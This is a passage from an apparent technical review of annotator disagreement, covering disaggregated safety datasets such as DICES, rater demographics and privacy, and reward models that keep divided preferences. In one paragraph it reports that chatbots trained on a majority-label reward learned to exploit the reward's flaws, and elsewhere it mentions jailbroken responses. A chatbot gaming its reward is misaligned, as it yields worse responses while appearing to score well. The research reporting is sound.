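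These results don't isolate the effect of the number of votes per item. The single labels came from the ordinary MNLI training data, while the ten-vote items and the test items both came from ChaosNLI, a set of items selected for being contested and labelled by new annotators. The second model was therefore trained on the same kind of item it was tested on, labelled by the same group of people. In a run with more training data, its accuracy rose from 60.4% to 69.1% against the new majority labels but fell from 67.0% to 64.6% against the original ones, which suggests that it learned the new annotators' habits. Zhang and colleagues also found no meaningful difference between 5, 10 and 20 votes per item. A fairer test would compare one vote on each of 5,000 ChaosNLI-style items with ten votes on each of 500.

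In the same run, training on the small set of ten-vote items still reduced the KL divergence from 0.799 to 0.180. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.324, about three quarters of that improvement, but also made the model uncertain about clear items.

In *More Labels or Cases?*, Gruber, Hechinger and colleagues (2024) also recommend more votes on fewer items, but for a different purpose. They fitted a statistical model to the votes on the 1,514 SNLI items in ChaosNLI, without using the sentences. They assumed that each item has one true label, which determines how votes divide. For a truly neutral item, the estimated shares are 79% neutral, 14% entailment and 7% contradiction. They then refitted the model to random samples of the data to see how much its boundaries between the three classes moved.

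With 5,000 votes spread over 1,000 items, the boundaries were unstable. With the same number of votes on 50 items, the boundaries still varied, but their average was close to the result from the full data. With 1,000 items, 25 votes per item gave fairly stable results, and using more than 50 per item improved them little.

This is good evidence about estimating the model's parameters but not about training a classifier, because Gruber and colleagues did not train one. The model's output also does not estimate the label distribution. For example, if an item receives 60 votes for neutral, 40 for contradiction and none for entailment, the model with the published parameters assigns a probability of almost 1 to contradiction being the true label. A classifier trained on that probability would learn a hard label that most annotators did not choose.

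The case for several votes per item is stronger in testing. Suppose a model predicts that 50% of people would call each post hateful. In one test set, every post divides people evenly, so the model is exactly right. In another, people agree completely, but half the posts are hateful and half are not, so every prediction is off by 50 points. With one vote per post, the test sets look identical, and the model has a Brier score of 0.5 on both. With two votes per post, the two votes agree half the time in the first set and always in the second.

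One vote per item is enough to rank models by Brier or log score if there are many test items. With two or more votes per item, we can subtract the floor (the expected score of a perfect prediction) and estimate how far a model is from the label distribution on average. Judging a model's prediction for a particular item takes many more votes, since even 50 leave a typical error of about seven percentage points on a 60-40 split.

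## What do datasets that publish every rater's label make possible?

Collecting several labels per item helps other researchers only if the dataset's makers publish those labels. Researchers call a dataset disaggregated if it includes each annotator's label instead of only a combined one. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, distinguish four levels of detail in what datasets release.

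| Published for each item | What users can do with it |
|---|---|
| One combined label | Train and test on a single answer |
| Vote shares or counts | Make soft labels |
| Each vote, with an annotator ID | Model individuals and check their reliability |
| Each vote, with an ID and the annotator's traits | Compare groups and see whom the annotators represent |

Soft-label training on ChaosNLI or CIFAR-10H needs only the vote counts. Counts are more useful than percentages, because 60% could mean 3 votes out of 5 or 30 out of 50, and the sampling error is about three times as large with 5 votes.

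Modelling individual raters, including in reward models that learn each person's preferences, requires each rater to have the same ID across items. NLPositionality, a set of hate-speech judgments, has IDs only for sessions. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* that a session may not correspond to one person. A model trained on these labels could treat one person's two sessions as two raters.

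Stable IDs also let researchers study how each person uses a rating scale. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) test whether a rater's scores track the severity of unsafe content, using the other raters' scores as the reference. One of their measures amounts to the probability that the rater scores a randomly chosen unsafe item above a randomly chosen safe one. Without IDs, they could not exclude the rater's own scores from the reference.

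### Two sets of chatbot conversations

DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) has all of this information. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, started with conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into giving an unsafe reply. Each conversation has at most five turns, and raters judged the chatbot's last reply. The dataset has two parts:

- DICES-990 contains 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each. The 173 raters lived in the United States or India, and each saw only some of the conversations. They answered 24 safety questions about each one.
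- DICES-350 contains 350 conversations. All 123 raters lived in the United States and rated every conversation on 16 safety questions. After excluding 19 raters for poor work, Aroyo and colleagues had 104 ratings per conversation.

In DICES-350, raters answer eight questions about harmful content, four about unfair bias, two about company policies on matters such as endorsing products, and one each about misinformation and political content. Each answer is "yes", "no" or "unsure". A single "yes" makes that rater's overall judgment "unsafe". If there is no "yes" but at least one "unsure", the judgment is "unsure". Otherwise it is "safe". Just over 60% of the overall judgments were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

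This rule makes the overall judgment depend on the number of questions. If a rater wrongly answered "yes" to 1% of questions about harmless replies, about 15% of those replies would count as unsafe with 16 questions, and about 21% with 24. Comparisons of the overall rates in the two parts of DICES are therefore unreliable, but users can avoid the problem by using the answers to individual questions.

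### What one label hid

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from DICES-350. A person suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replies, "Great! I will be here when you return!" Of the 104 raters, 61 judged the reply unsafe, 35 judged it safe, and 8 were unsure. The majority label is "unsafe", but only 36% of the 25 White raters chose it, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters.

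The majority label doesn't show how many raters disagreed with it, and even the full vote counts don't show how the groups differed. With 61 "unsafe" votes among 104 people, anywhere from none to all of the 25 White raters could have chosen "unsafe".

Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an example, so it is weak evidence of a general difference between Black and White raters. Even if the two groups held the same views, a gap this large would appear by chance in about 2% of conversations with similarly divided ratings.

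Individual votes also let users combine labels by a rule other than majority vote. A safety expert labelled every conversation in DICES-350, and five others checked the label. The expert label differed from the raters' majority in 34% of conversations. In 30%, the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe"; the reverse happened in only 4%. A developer who wants a more cautious standard could flag any reply that at least, say, 30% of raters find unsafe, which is impossible if the dataset contains only the majority label.

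Users of a disaggregated dataset can also reconsider which raters to exclude. Homan and colleagues treated unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as one sign of unreliability. They inspected the suspicious cases by hand before removing anyone, but a careful rater with unpopular views could still look unreliable by this test. Users can't check for such mistakes if the dataset contains only the combined labels.

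Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz used individual labels to test how well majority votes represent individual annotators. They measured each annotator's agreement with the majority labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance. For disgust in the GoEmotions comments, kappa was below 0.3 for 27 of the 82 annotators. In a sentiment dataset, about a third of the 1,481 annotators had similarly low agreement.

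In the sentiment data, White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42, compared with 0.37 for Black annotators. The researchers report the difference as statistically significant, but their test uses 2,390 observations, more than the number of annotators, so the result needs checking. The difference is also small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was about 0.26.

### What analyses of DICES found

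Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, tested whether members of a demographic group agree with one another more than they agree with everyone else. They divide the agreement within the group by its agreement with outsiders:

GAI = C_I / C_X

A group association index (GAI) of 1 means group membership makes no difference. To test for statistical significance, the researchers shuffled the raters' demographic profiles many times and recalculated the index each time.

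In DICES-350, neither age nor gender had a significant effect on its own. Among the racial groups, only Latine raters had an index significantly above 1, at 1.14. Combining race and gender revealed larger differences. Agreement among White men was 0.218, compared with 0.173 between them and everyone else, for an index of 1.26. White women had an index of 0.75, so looking only at race or only at gender would hide the contrast between them. Asian women had an index of 0.54, meaning they agreed more with outsiders than with one another. But there were only nine White men and nine Asian women, so one or two unusual raters could change these figures considerably.

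Homan and colleagues analyzed both parts of DICES with a multilevel model, which estimates the effects of raters' traits while allowing for differences between individual raters and conversations. They found that race and gender mattered more in combination than separately. The odds of judging a conversation unsafe were about half as high for East Asian women as for White men, while South Asian women were less likely than White raters to call one safe. Older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, an age effect that *GRASP* did not find. The two findings are compatible, because a group can be stricter on average without its members agreeing about which conversations are unsafe.

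Saakyan and colleagues used a similar model on eight safety datasets, including DICES-990. In its basic form, the rating that person i gives item j is

H_ij = β_0 + u_i + v_j + ε_ij

where β_0 is the overall average, u_i is how strict the person is, v_j is how severe the item is, and ε_ij is everything else. Adding age, gender and ethnicity explained only about 5% of the variation in strictness on average, and so did adding the cultural region a person came from. This fits the earlier finding that a person's own labels predict that person's answers much better than traits do.

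However, these trait effects raise or lower a person's ratings on every item, so they cannot represent a group that objects only to certain items, as Black raters may have done with the lynching reply. Saakyan and colleagues looked at individual items and estimated that about 10% were unsafe to people from a particular cultural background but would probably be labelled safe by annotators chosen without regard to culture.

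### How other datasets compare

The table compares DICES with other disaggregated datasets. Most of the figures for PRISM, DIVE and NLPositionality come from Saakyan and colleagues, the figures for D3CODE come from *GRASP*, and the figures for MultiPICo come from Leonardelli and colleagues. The size of Kumar and colleagues' 2021 toxicity dataset comes from *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026). For the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, the table covers only the 70 reference comments described in *System1-Arena* (2026).

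| Dataset | What people judged | Items | Labels per item | Annotator IDs | Main traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | Safety of chatbot replies | 350 | 104 | Yes | Gender, race, age |
| DICES-990 | Safety of chatbot replies | 990 | 60–70 | Yes | Country, gender, race, age, education |
| Kumar and colleagues | Toxicity of comments | 107,620 | 5 | Yes | Gender, race, age, education, politics |
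| Measuring Hate Speech, reference set | Hate speech | 70 | 240–815 | Yes | Gender, race, age |
| MultiPICo | Irony | 18,778 | 2–21 | Yes | Gender, age, ethnicity, nationality |
| D3CODE | Offensiveness of posts | 4,554 | 24 or more | Yes | Region, gender, age, economic status |
| PRISM | Their own chatbot conversations | 7,500 | 1 | Yes | Country, gender, age, ethnicity, education |
| DIVE | Safety of generated images | 1,000 | 32 | Yes | Country, gender, age, ethnicity |
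| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 299 | 18 | Sessions only | Country, gender, age, ethnicity |

The datasets suit different purposes. DICES-350 can show how opinion divides on a single reply, but 350 conversations are few for training a model. The toxicity dataset has about 15 times as many labels, spread thinly over many comments. It also oversamples the kinds of comments that divide people, so it overstates how often people disagree about ordinary posts.

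*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) introduced DIVE, which pairs 1,000 prompts with the images a model generated from them. Its raters came from 30 groups defined by combinations of demographic traits, and they also wrote 5,372 comments. Each image has about 32 ratings, or roughly one from each group, which is enough to compare groups across the whole dataset but not on a single image. *PluriHarms* (2026) collected ratings of how harmful prompts are, along with demographic and psychological surveys of the raters. It leaves out the models' replies to avoid spreading harmful material.

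### The cost of large panels

Rating a DICES-350 conversation took a median of two minutes. At that pace, the 43,050 ratings from all 123 raters would take about 1,400 hours. Aroyo and colleagues do not report what they paid raters, but at the $15 an hour that *PluriHarms* paid, the ratings would cost about $21,500. Using five raters per conversation would cost less than $900.

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues suggest starting by having a broad pool of raters label a small set of items. The project can then test which rater traits matter for its task and recruit raters for the remaining items mainly by those traits. A small pilot may miss differences that appear only when traits are combined, such as those between White men and White women.

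### Could someone identify the raters?

Each published trait makes raters easier to identify, even without their names. DICES-350 has 104 raters. Two genders, three age groups and five racial groups make 30 combinations, which is an average of three to four raters each. Adding three levels of education would reduce that average to about one. The raters aren't evenly spread across these groups, and *GRASP* counts only two White millennials. Someone who knows that a particular White millennial took part could narrow that person's ratings down to one of two sets.

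Homan and colleagues merged small groups of raters to protect anonymity. Their "Other" category contains four Middle Eastern or North African raters, two who preferred not to give their race, and one who chose "Other". They estimated that this group had 2.6 times the odds of White raters of giving an answer other than "safe". But the merged group has no clear meaning, so nobody can tell whose view of safety the result reflects.

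Consent and optional questions also reduce the risk. DICES raters signed a consent form and could decline to answer any demographic question. This leaves gaps in the data for researchers. In Homan and colleagues' analysis, 44 of the 252 raters did not report their race. *PluriHarms* collected no directly identifying information but warns that its findings could still help someone profile or stereotype people.

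Dataset makers who cannot safely publish each annotator's traits can describe the annotators as a group. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) recommends analyzing how annotators disagree along demographic lines and sharing the results with users. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) provides a standard field for annotator demographics. These summaries show who took part, but they cannot be used to model individual annotators.

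### When annotators share few items

Two raters can be compared directly only on items they both labelled. In the toxicity dataset, each rater labelled about 31 of the 107,620 comments, so if the comments were assigned at random, two raters would have an average of 0.009 comments in common. In DICES-350, every rater labelled all 350 conversations, so any two can be compared on the full set.

Having several people rate the same small batch is a cheaper compromise. D3CODE divides its posts into sets of 35, each rated in full by at least 24 people, so people who rated the same set can be compared on 35 posts. A shared reference set, like the 70 comments in Measuring Hate Speech, can be used to compare many more annotators.

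Multilevel models can use indirect connections between annotators, but some datasets have none. In CulturalFrames, a 2025 dataset of stereotype ratings, people from each culture rated different images. If one culture's ratings are higher, the raters may be stricter or their images may be worse. PRISM has a similar problem because each person rated only their own conversations with a chatbot. With one rating per conversation, the model cannot separate the severity of the conversation, v_j, from the random error, ε_ij. Having several people rate even a few of the same conversations would help separate them.

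## How can a reward model keep disagreement about preferences?

Chatbots learn partly from people's judgments of which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these judgments to train a reward model, which gives each response a score called its reward. They then train the chatbot to produce responses with high rewards. In PRISM, only one person judged each conversation, but in other preference datasets, several people judged the same pair of responses, and their votes can split like any other labels.

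### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference between two rewards determines how likely a person is to prefer one response to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. This is the softmax function with two labels, so the soft-label loss works here too. If a share p of the annotators prefers A, and d is the difference in rewards, the cross-entropy is

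L = −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln σ(−d)

and its slope is σ(d) − p, again prediction minus target.

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A. With the vote share as the target, the slope is zero when σ(d) = 0.6, which means d = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. With the majority label as the target, the slope is σ(d) − 1, which is negative for every d, so training on the pair keeps increasing d until something else, such as early stopping, limits it.

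| Share preferring A | Best difference, soft target | Best difference, majority target |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | no limit |
| 75% | 1.10 | no limit |
| 90% | 2.20 | no limit |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

### How do standard reward models treat divided pairs?

Annotators often disagree about which of two responses is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets that consist mainly of real user requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, with four annotators each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators rated the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5. The study counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this rule, 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs were divided.

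The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs to look for the causes. Length was the most common, contributing to 38% of the disagreements in the MultiPref sample and 44% in the HelpSteer2 sample. In one pair, the user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and one response has 356 words while the other has 53. Errors in the responses contributed to only 14% and 24%. These causes are the researchers' interpretations, and they agreed with one another moderately (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 and 0.62).

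To see how reward models handle such pairs, Zhang and colleagues trained several from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. One kind predicts each response's helpfulness rating instead of using the Bradley-Terry model. The table shows the average gap between its predicted ratings for the two responses after training on HelpSteer2's combined ratings.

| Held-out pairs | Average difference in reward |
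|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on the better response | 1.57 |
| Divided | 1.22 |
| Divided, with strong preferences on both sides | 1.34 |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.86 |

When people were strongly divided over a pair of responses, the difference between the two rewards was 85% as large as when people agreed. A chatbot trained on these rewards would learn to favor one side almost as strongly as if people had agreed.

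Zhang and colleagues report the same problem for Bradley-Terry models, even with repeated labelling. Training on every vote made these models less confident. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed on a preference, the average probability for the higher-reward response fell from 0.79 to 0.67. But the models still failed to separate divided pairs from the rest, much like the cyberbullying models that predicted a similar split for most comments. The soft target is correct in principle, but a reward model can give a new 60-40 pair a reward difference of 0.41 only if it can predict from the text how people will divide.

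### What can't a single reward express?

The Bradley-Terry model treats people's votes as noisy measurements of one shared set of rewards. If 60% of votes favor A over B, the fitted reward for A is 0.41 higher than the reward for B. Like a 60-40 soft label, this difference is the same whether everyone slightly prefers A, or 60% of people firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B.

With three or more responses, a single reward for each may not reproduce the vote shares. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them C, B, A. Then 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer A to C. Rewards that exactly fit the first two shares put A and C 0.81 apart, which implies that 69% prefer A to C. The rewards that best fit all three shares predict 57% for A over B and for B over C, and 63% for A over C.

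### Pooled preferences follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the rewards represent when people disagree. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the votes but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was. They prove that Bradley-Terry rewards then rank responses by their Borda count, the average share of people who prefer a response to each of the alternatives:

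BC(a) = (1/m) Σ_b p(a, b)

Here m is the number of responses and p(a, b) is the share of people who prefer a to b, with p(a, a) set to ½. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

The proof compares slopes. At the minimum of the loss, the slope for every reward is zero, so each response a satisfies

Σ_b σ(r_a − r_b) = Σ_b p(a, b)

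The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r_a for every response, and the right-hand side is m times the Borda count, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues also add a small penalty on large rewards to guarantee that a minimum exists, but this doesn't change the ranking.

The paper gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. When a student asks about funding, it can describe merit scholarships, the Pell Grant (a US program for low-income students), or all the options in a general overview. Two groups of students rank these answers as follows.

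| Group | Share | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-income | 60% | Scholarships | Overview | Pell Grant |
| Lower-income | 40% | Overview | Pell Grant | Scholarships |

The Borda counts are 0.63 for the overview, 0.57 for scholarships and 0.30 for the Pell Grant. The overview gets the highest reward even though 60% of students prefer the scholarships answer, so pooling doesn't always favor the majority's first choice. If the data had never included the Pell Grant answer, the scholarships answer would have received the highest reward, so the ranking of two responses can depend on which other responses the annotators compared.

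The higher-income students could also get their way by voting dishonestly. If they pretended to prefer the Pell Grant answer to the overview, the overview's count would drop to 0.43 and scholarships would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues use results from voting theory to show that annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences like this.

Votes also don't record how much people care. Suppose 80 of 100 students have a high income and would each gain one unit of benefit if the chatbot left out the Pell Grant, while the other 20 would each gain ten units if the chatbot mentioned it. Including the grant produces more total benefit, 200 units against 80, but students would vote 80-20 to leave it out. A model that fits numerical ratings by least squares would learn the average benefit if people rate benefits on the same scale.

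### Rewards with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which a reward model predicts a distribution of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. They tested it on a dataset in which some annotators had to choose the more helpful response and others the response that avoided helping with a harmful request. The reward model wasn't given the instruction behind each vote, but its score distributions showed where the two goals conflicted.

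Scoring each response by the low end of its distribution also greatly reduced how often the reward model favored "jailbroken" responses, which comply with a harmful request because a user has tricked the chatbot. The conflict in this dataset came from different instructions, so the experiment is weaker evidence about people who disagree under the same instructions. For that case, Zhang and colleagues found that their own distributional rewards were better than standard ones at distinguishing response pairs that people disagreed on from pairs they agreed on, with a ROC AUC 0.16 higher.

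A common version gives each response a bell curve with mean r and standard deviation s. The probability that a person prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that pairwise votes can't determine these numbers. A 60-40 split requires the fraction inside Φ to be 0.25. If both standard deviations are 1, the means must differ by 0.36, and if both are 10, they must differ by 3.6. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number never changes a prediction.

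Their solution is to label individual responses against two fixed quality thresholds, or anchors, roughly "bad", "normal" and "good". Let q_1 and q_2 be the probabilities that a response exceeds the lower threshold τ_1 and the upper threshold τ_2. Then

s = (τ_2 − τ_1) / (Φ⁻¹(q_1) − Φ⁻¹(q_2))

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. A response that exceeds the lower threshold with probability 0.84 and the upper threshold with probability 0.16 has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the mean is still 0, but the standard deviation is about 3.9, as would happen with a response that many people love and many others hate.

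Fang and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on datasets with several votes per pair and tested them on the benchmarks RewardBench and PPE-P. The table shows accuracy on both benchmarks and the Brier score (lower is better) on PPE-P. The anchor labels in the last row of each group came from a DeepSeek language model.

| Training data | Reward model | RewardBench accuracy | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier score |
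|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Bradley-Terry, majority label | 75.9% | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| MultiPref | Bradley-Terry, soft label | 71.7% | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref | Bell curve, soft label | 73.2% | 57.7% | 0.242 |
| MultiPref | Bell curve with anchors | 80.4% | 58.2% | 0.239 |
| HelpSteer3 | Bradley-Terry, majority label | 77.7% | 60.3% | 0.285 |
| HelpSteer3 | Bradley-Terry, soft label | 79.4% | 60.9% | 0.267 |
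| HelpSteer3 | Bell curve, soft label | 78.7% | 60.3% | 0.264 |
| HelpSteer3 | Bell curve with anchors | 83.8% | 61.4% | 0.246 |

Soft labels improved the Brier score on PPE-P for both datasets, but after training on MultiPref they lowered accuracy on RewardBench by about four points. Adding a standard deviation without anchors made little difference. The anchored models did best on RewardBench, but the gain may have little to do with modelling disagreement, because their anchor labels included a strong language model's opinion of each response, which the other models did not receive. The anchor labels also did not come from a panel of people, so it's unclear how far the fitted standard deviations measure human disagreement.

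### An ensemble that divides as people do

Instead of giving one reward a spread, developers can train several reward models that disagree with one another. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, call such an ensemble pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the share of reward functions that score A above B equals the share of people who prefer A. With reward functions r_1 to r_k and weights α_1 to α_k that add up to 1, the ensemble's share is

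p̂(A, B) = Σ_j α_j · 1[r_j(A) > r_j(B)]

where the bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The ensemble is ε-calibrated if the average squared difference between its shares and people's shares is at most ε. For the two groups that ranked A, B and C in opposite orders, an ensemble of two reward functions with weights 0.6 and 0.4 is perfectly calibrated.

This method needs only vote shares, not annotator IDs or demographic groups. But the reward functions may not correspond to real groups of people, because many different mixtures of opinion produce the same shares.

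Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with known vote shares, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP. An approximate solution with mean squared error ε needs only on the order of 1/ε reward functions. Suppose we draw k people at random and give each person's own reward function equal weight. If a share p of the population prefers one response in a pair, the expected squared error on that pair is p(1 − p)/k, which is never more than 1/(4k). Some draw must do at least as well as the average, so 25 reward functions are enough for an ε of 0.01, a typical error of ten percentage points, however large the population is. This argument shows that a small ensemble exists but doesn't give a practical way to build one, because nobody can observe a person's complete reward function.

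A calibrated ensemble could include a reward function that represents an extreme view. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove outliers without losing much calibration, but the guarantee is weak when people disagree a lot. It limits only reward functions that disagree with a random annotator more than twice as often as the best possible function does. On MultiPref, an average of 63% of annotators side with the majority, so the best function disagrees at least 37% of the time and the worst possible one about 63%. Since no function can reach 74%, the guarantee doesn't exclude any outliers on this dataset.

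The researchers build an ensemble by training one reward model on the vote shares, then training each further model on the remaining errors, up to a total of eight models. On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models had a lower squared error on held-out prompts than any single reward function could achieve by always siding with the majority. The gains levelled off at about six models.

That comparison is easier to win than it sounds. A function that always sides with the majority predicts 100% for every pair, which is far off when people are divided. Two exactly opposite reward functions with equal weights predict 50% for every pair regardless of what people prefer, yet they have a lower squared error whenever the average majority is below 75%. The average is below 75% in MultiPref and just below it, at 74%, in HelpSteer2. The results on Reddit summaries, where the average majority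 is 84%, are better evidence that an ensemble learned something. A Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels would be a harder baseline to beat, because it can predict probabilities such as 60% with a single reward function.

Matching every pairwise share doesn't guarantee the right share of first choices either. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, give an example in which people are equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings of three items. The model in their example correctly predicts 50% for every pair, but it gives too much probability to two opposite rankings. As a result, it predicts that the item ranked second in both is the first choice of 17% of people instead of 33%. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of pairwise data can remove this limit. Annotators would have to rank larger sets of responses.

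### Automated judges that report a share

Developers also use language models instead of people as judges to compare responses. Zhang and colleagues found that these judges consistently pick a winner even when people disagree. This penalizes chatbots that, for example, ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous.

In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained judge models to predict the percentage of people who would prefer a response. They compared two ways of using about 50,000 votes. In one, the judge learned to reproduce the vote shares for 5,000 prompts with ten votes each. In the other, it was trained by reinforcement learning on 50,000 prompts with one vote each. If the judge gave a probability q and the vote was y (1 or 0), the reward was 1 − (q − y)². This is a proper scoring rule, so the average reward is highest when q equals the true share.

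The table gives the mean squared error against ten votes per pair on 1,000 held-out prompts, and how often the judge picked the majority's choice.

| Method | Error, Gemma 2 9B | Majority choice, Gemma | Error, Qwen 2.5 7B | Majority choice, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge's output probabilities | 0.116 | 80.7% | 0.178 | 73.8% |
| Same, with temperature scaling | 0.084 | 80.7% | 0.117 | 74.0% |
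| Trained on vote shares | 0.097 | 83.1% | 0.114 | 82.6% |
| Trained on single votes | 0.076 | 87.1% | 0.089 | 85.8% |

Training on single votes reduced error the most, but temperature scaling alone achieved about 80% of that reduction for Gemma and 70% for Qwen. For Gemma, temperature scaling also beat training on vote shares. The advantage of single votes over vote shares fits the earlier argument for labelling many items once, although the two kinds of label were also used with different training methods. The judges trained on single votes were also more consistent. When the researchers swapped the order of the two responses, the trained Qwen judge gave the same verdict 90% of the time, compared with 65% when the verdict came from the untrained judge's output probabilities.

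All the votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model playing randomly chosen personas, so the judges learned how a simulated population divides, not a human one. Li and colleagues also tested the judges on data from human experts, where Gemma trained on single votes agreed with the majority of three experts 73% of the time. That test used only majority labels, so it doesn't show whether the judges' stated percentages match how people divide.

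### Does a calibrated reward lead to a chatbot that serves several views?

A chatbot trained on a well-calibrated reward can still never give the response that a minority prefers. If 60% of people prefer response A to response B, and A's reward is 0.41 higher, a chatbot trained only to maximize the reward will always produce A, just as it would if the difference were 4.1.

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, which preserves some variety. If the strength of the penalty is β, the best policy, meaning the chatbot's probability of producing each response y, is

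π(y) ∝ π_0(y) exp(r(y) / β)

where π_0 is the original model's policy. If the original model produces A and B equally often, the trained chatbot produces A with probability σ(d/β). The last column of the table assumes that training on majority labels widened the difference to 3.

| β | Share of A, difference of 0.41 | Share of A, difference of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 99.8% |
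| 0.1 | 98% | almost 100% |

Soft labels therefore keep more variety in the chatbot's responses for a given penalty, but the responses match the 60-40 split only if β is 1.

Matching the split in users' preferences may not be the right aim. Suppose 60% of users prefer response A and 40% prefer B. If the chatbot always produces A, 60% of users get the response they prefer. If it produces A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, the minority sometimes gets its preferred response, but only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of users do overall. To give everyone their preferred response, the chatbot would need information about which kind of user it was talking to.

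Halpern and colleagues suggest training a separate chatbot on each reward function in an ensemble and using the chatbots in one of three ways. The system can show the user several responses or combine them into one, select the chatbot that best fits the user's stated preferences, or pick one at random according to the weights. They consider random selection most useful for creative work, and note that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested issues. They had the reward functions rank 100 candidate responses to each of 50 prompts and found that the rankings differed, but they have not tested whether users are better served.

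A distributional reward can lead a single chatbot to give less divisive responses. Suppose response A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, while B has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3. B has the lower mean but the higher tenth percentile, at 0.42 compared with −1.56. When Fang and colleagues selected the best of several responses by a low percentile instead of the mean, quality improved. They also found that chatbots trained with the majority-label Bradley-Terry reward soon produced worse responses as they learned to exploit flaws in the reward. Chatbots trained with the soft-label version maintained their quality better. But a single "gold" reward model judged quality in all these tests, so the results can't show whether the chatbots satisfied people with different views.

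Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the preferences. It applies the Bradley-Terry loss to a quantity h, which grows as the chatbot becomes more likely to produce A, and less likely to produce B, than the original model. With a soft target of 0.6, the loss is lowest at h = 0.41. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (Furuta et al., 2024) uses the vote share p differently. It takes a weighted geometric average of the two responses' probabilities, which changes the loss to −ln σ((2p − 1)h). The table shows how strongly each loss pushes h upward for a 60-40 pair.

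| Loss | At h = 0 | At h = 0.41 | At h = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Ordinary soft label | 0.10 | 0 | −0.28 |
| Geometric average | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Geometric averaging gives divided pairs less weight, and a 50-50 pair none, but it never stops pushing the model towards the majority's choice. Furuta and colleagues, who simulated the soft labels with language models, found that the ordinary soft-label loss fitted the preference distribution much better, but that geometric averaging produced better responses. A training method can therefore make a model better at predicting how people divide but worse at writing the responses they prefer, or the reverse.

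### Should divided votes count as noise?

Some developers still remove disagreement on purpose. In *Aligning Human Sense*, Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained reward models for generated videos, using ratings from four people per video. They kept the human ratings if all four people agreed, or if three agreed and the fourth was one step away. They treated the rest as unreliable, including cases where two people gave a 3 and two gave a 4. A model trained on the videos with reliable ratings then rescored the others, which accounted for 29% of the ratings of whether a video showed the right action and 43% of the ratings of motion.

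Rescoring raised the reward model's accuracy, excluding ties, from 80.3% to 83.3% on action and from 86.4% to 87.9% on motion. These percentages correspond to 66 test pairs, so the model got two more pairs right on action and one more on motion. The researchers describe the test pairs as "high-fidelity". If that means people agreed about them, the test couldn't detect any harm from rescoring on videos that divide viewers. Treating disagreement as error is easier to defend for action than for matters of taste, since a video either shows the requested action or doesn't.

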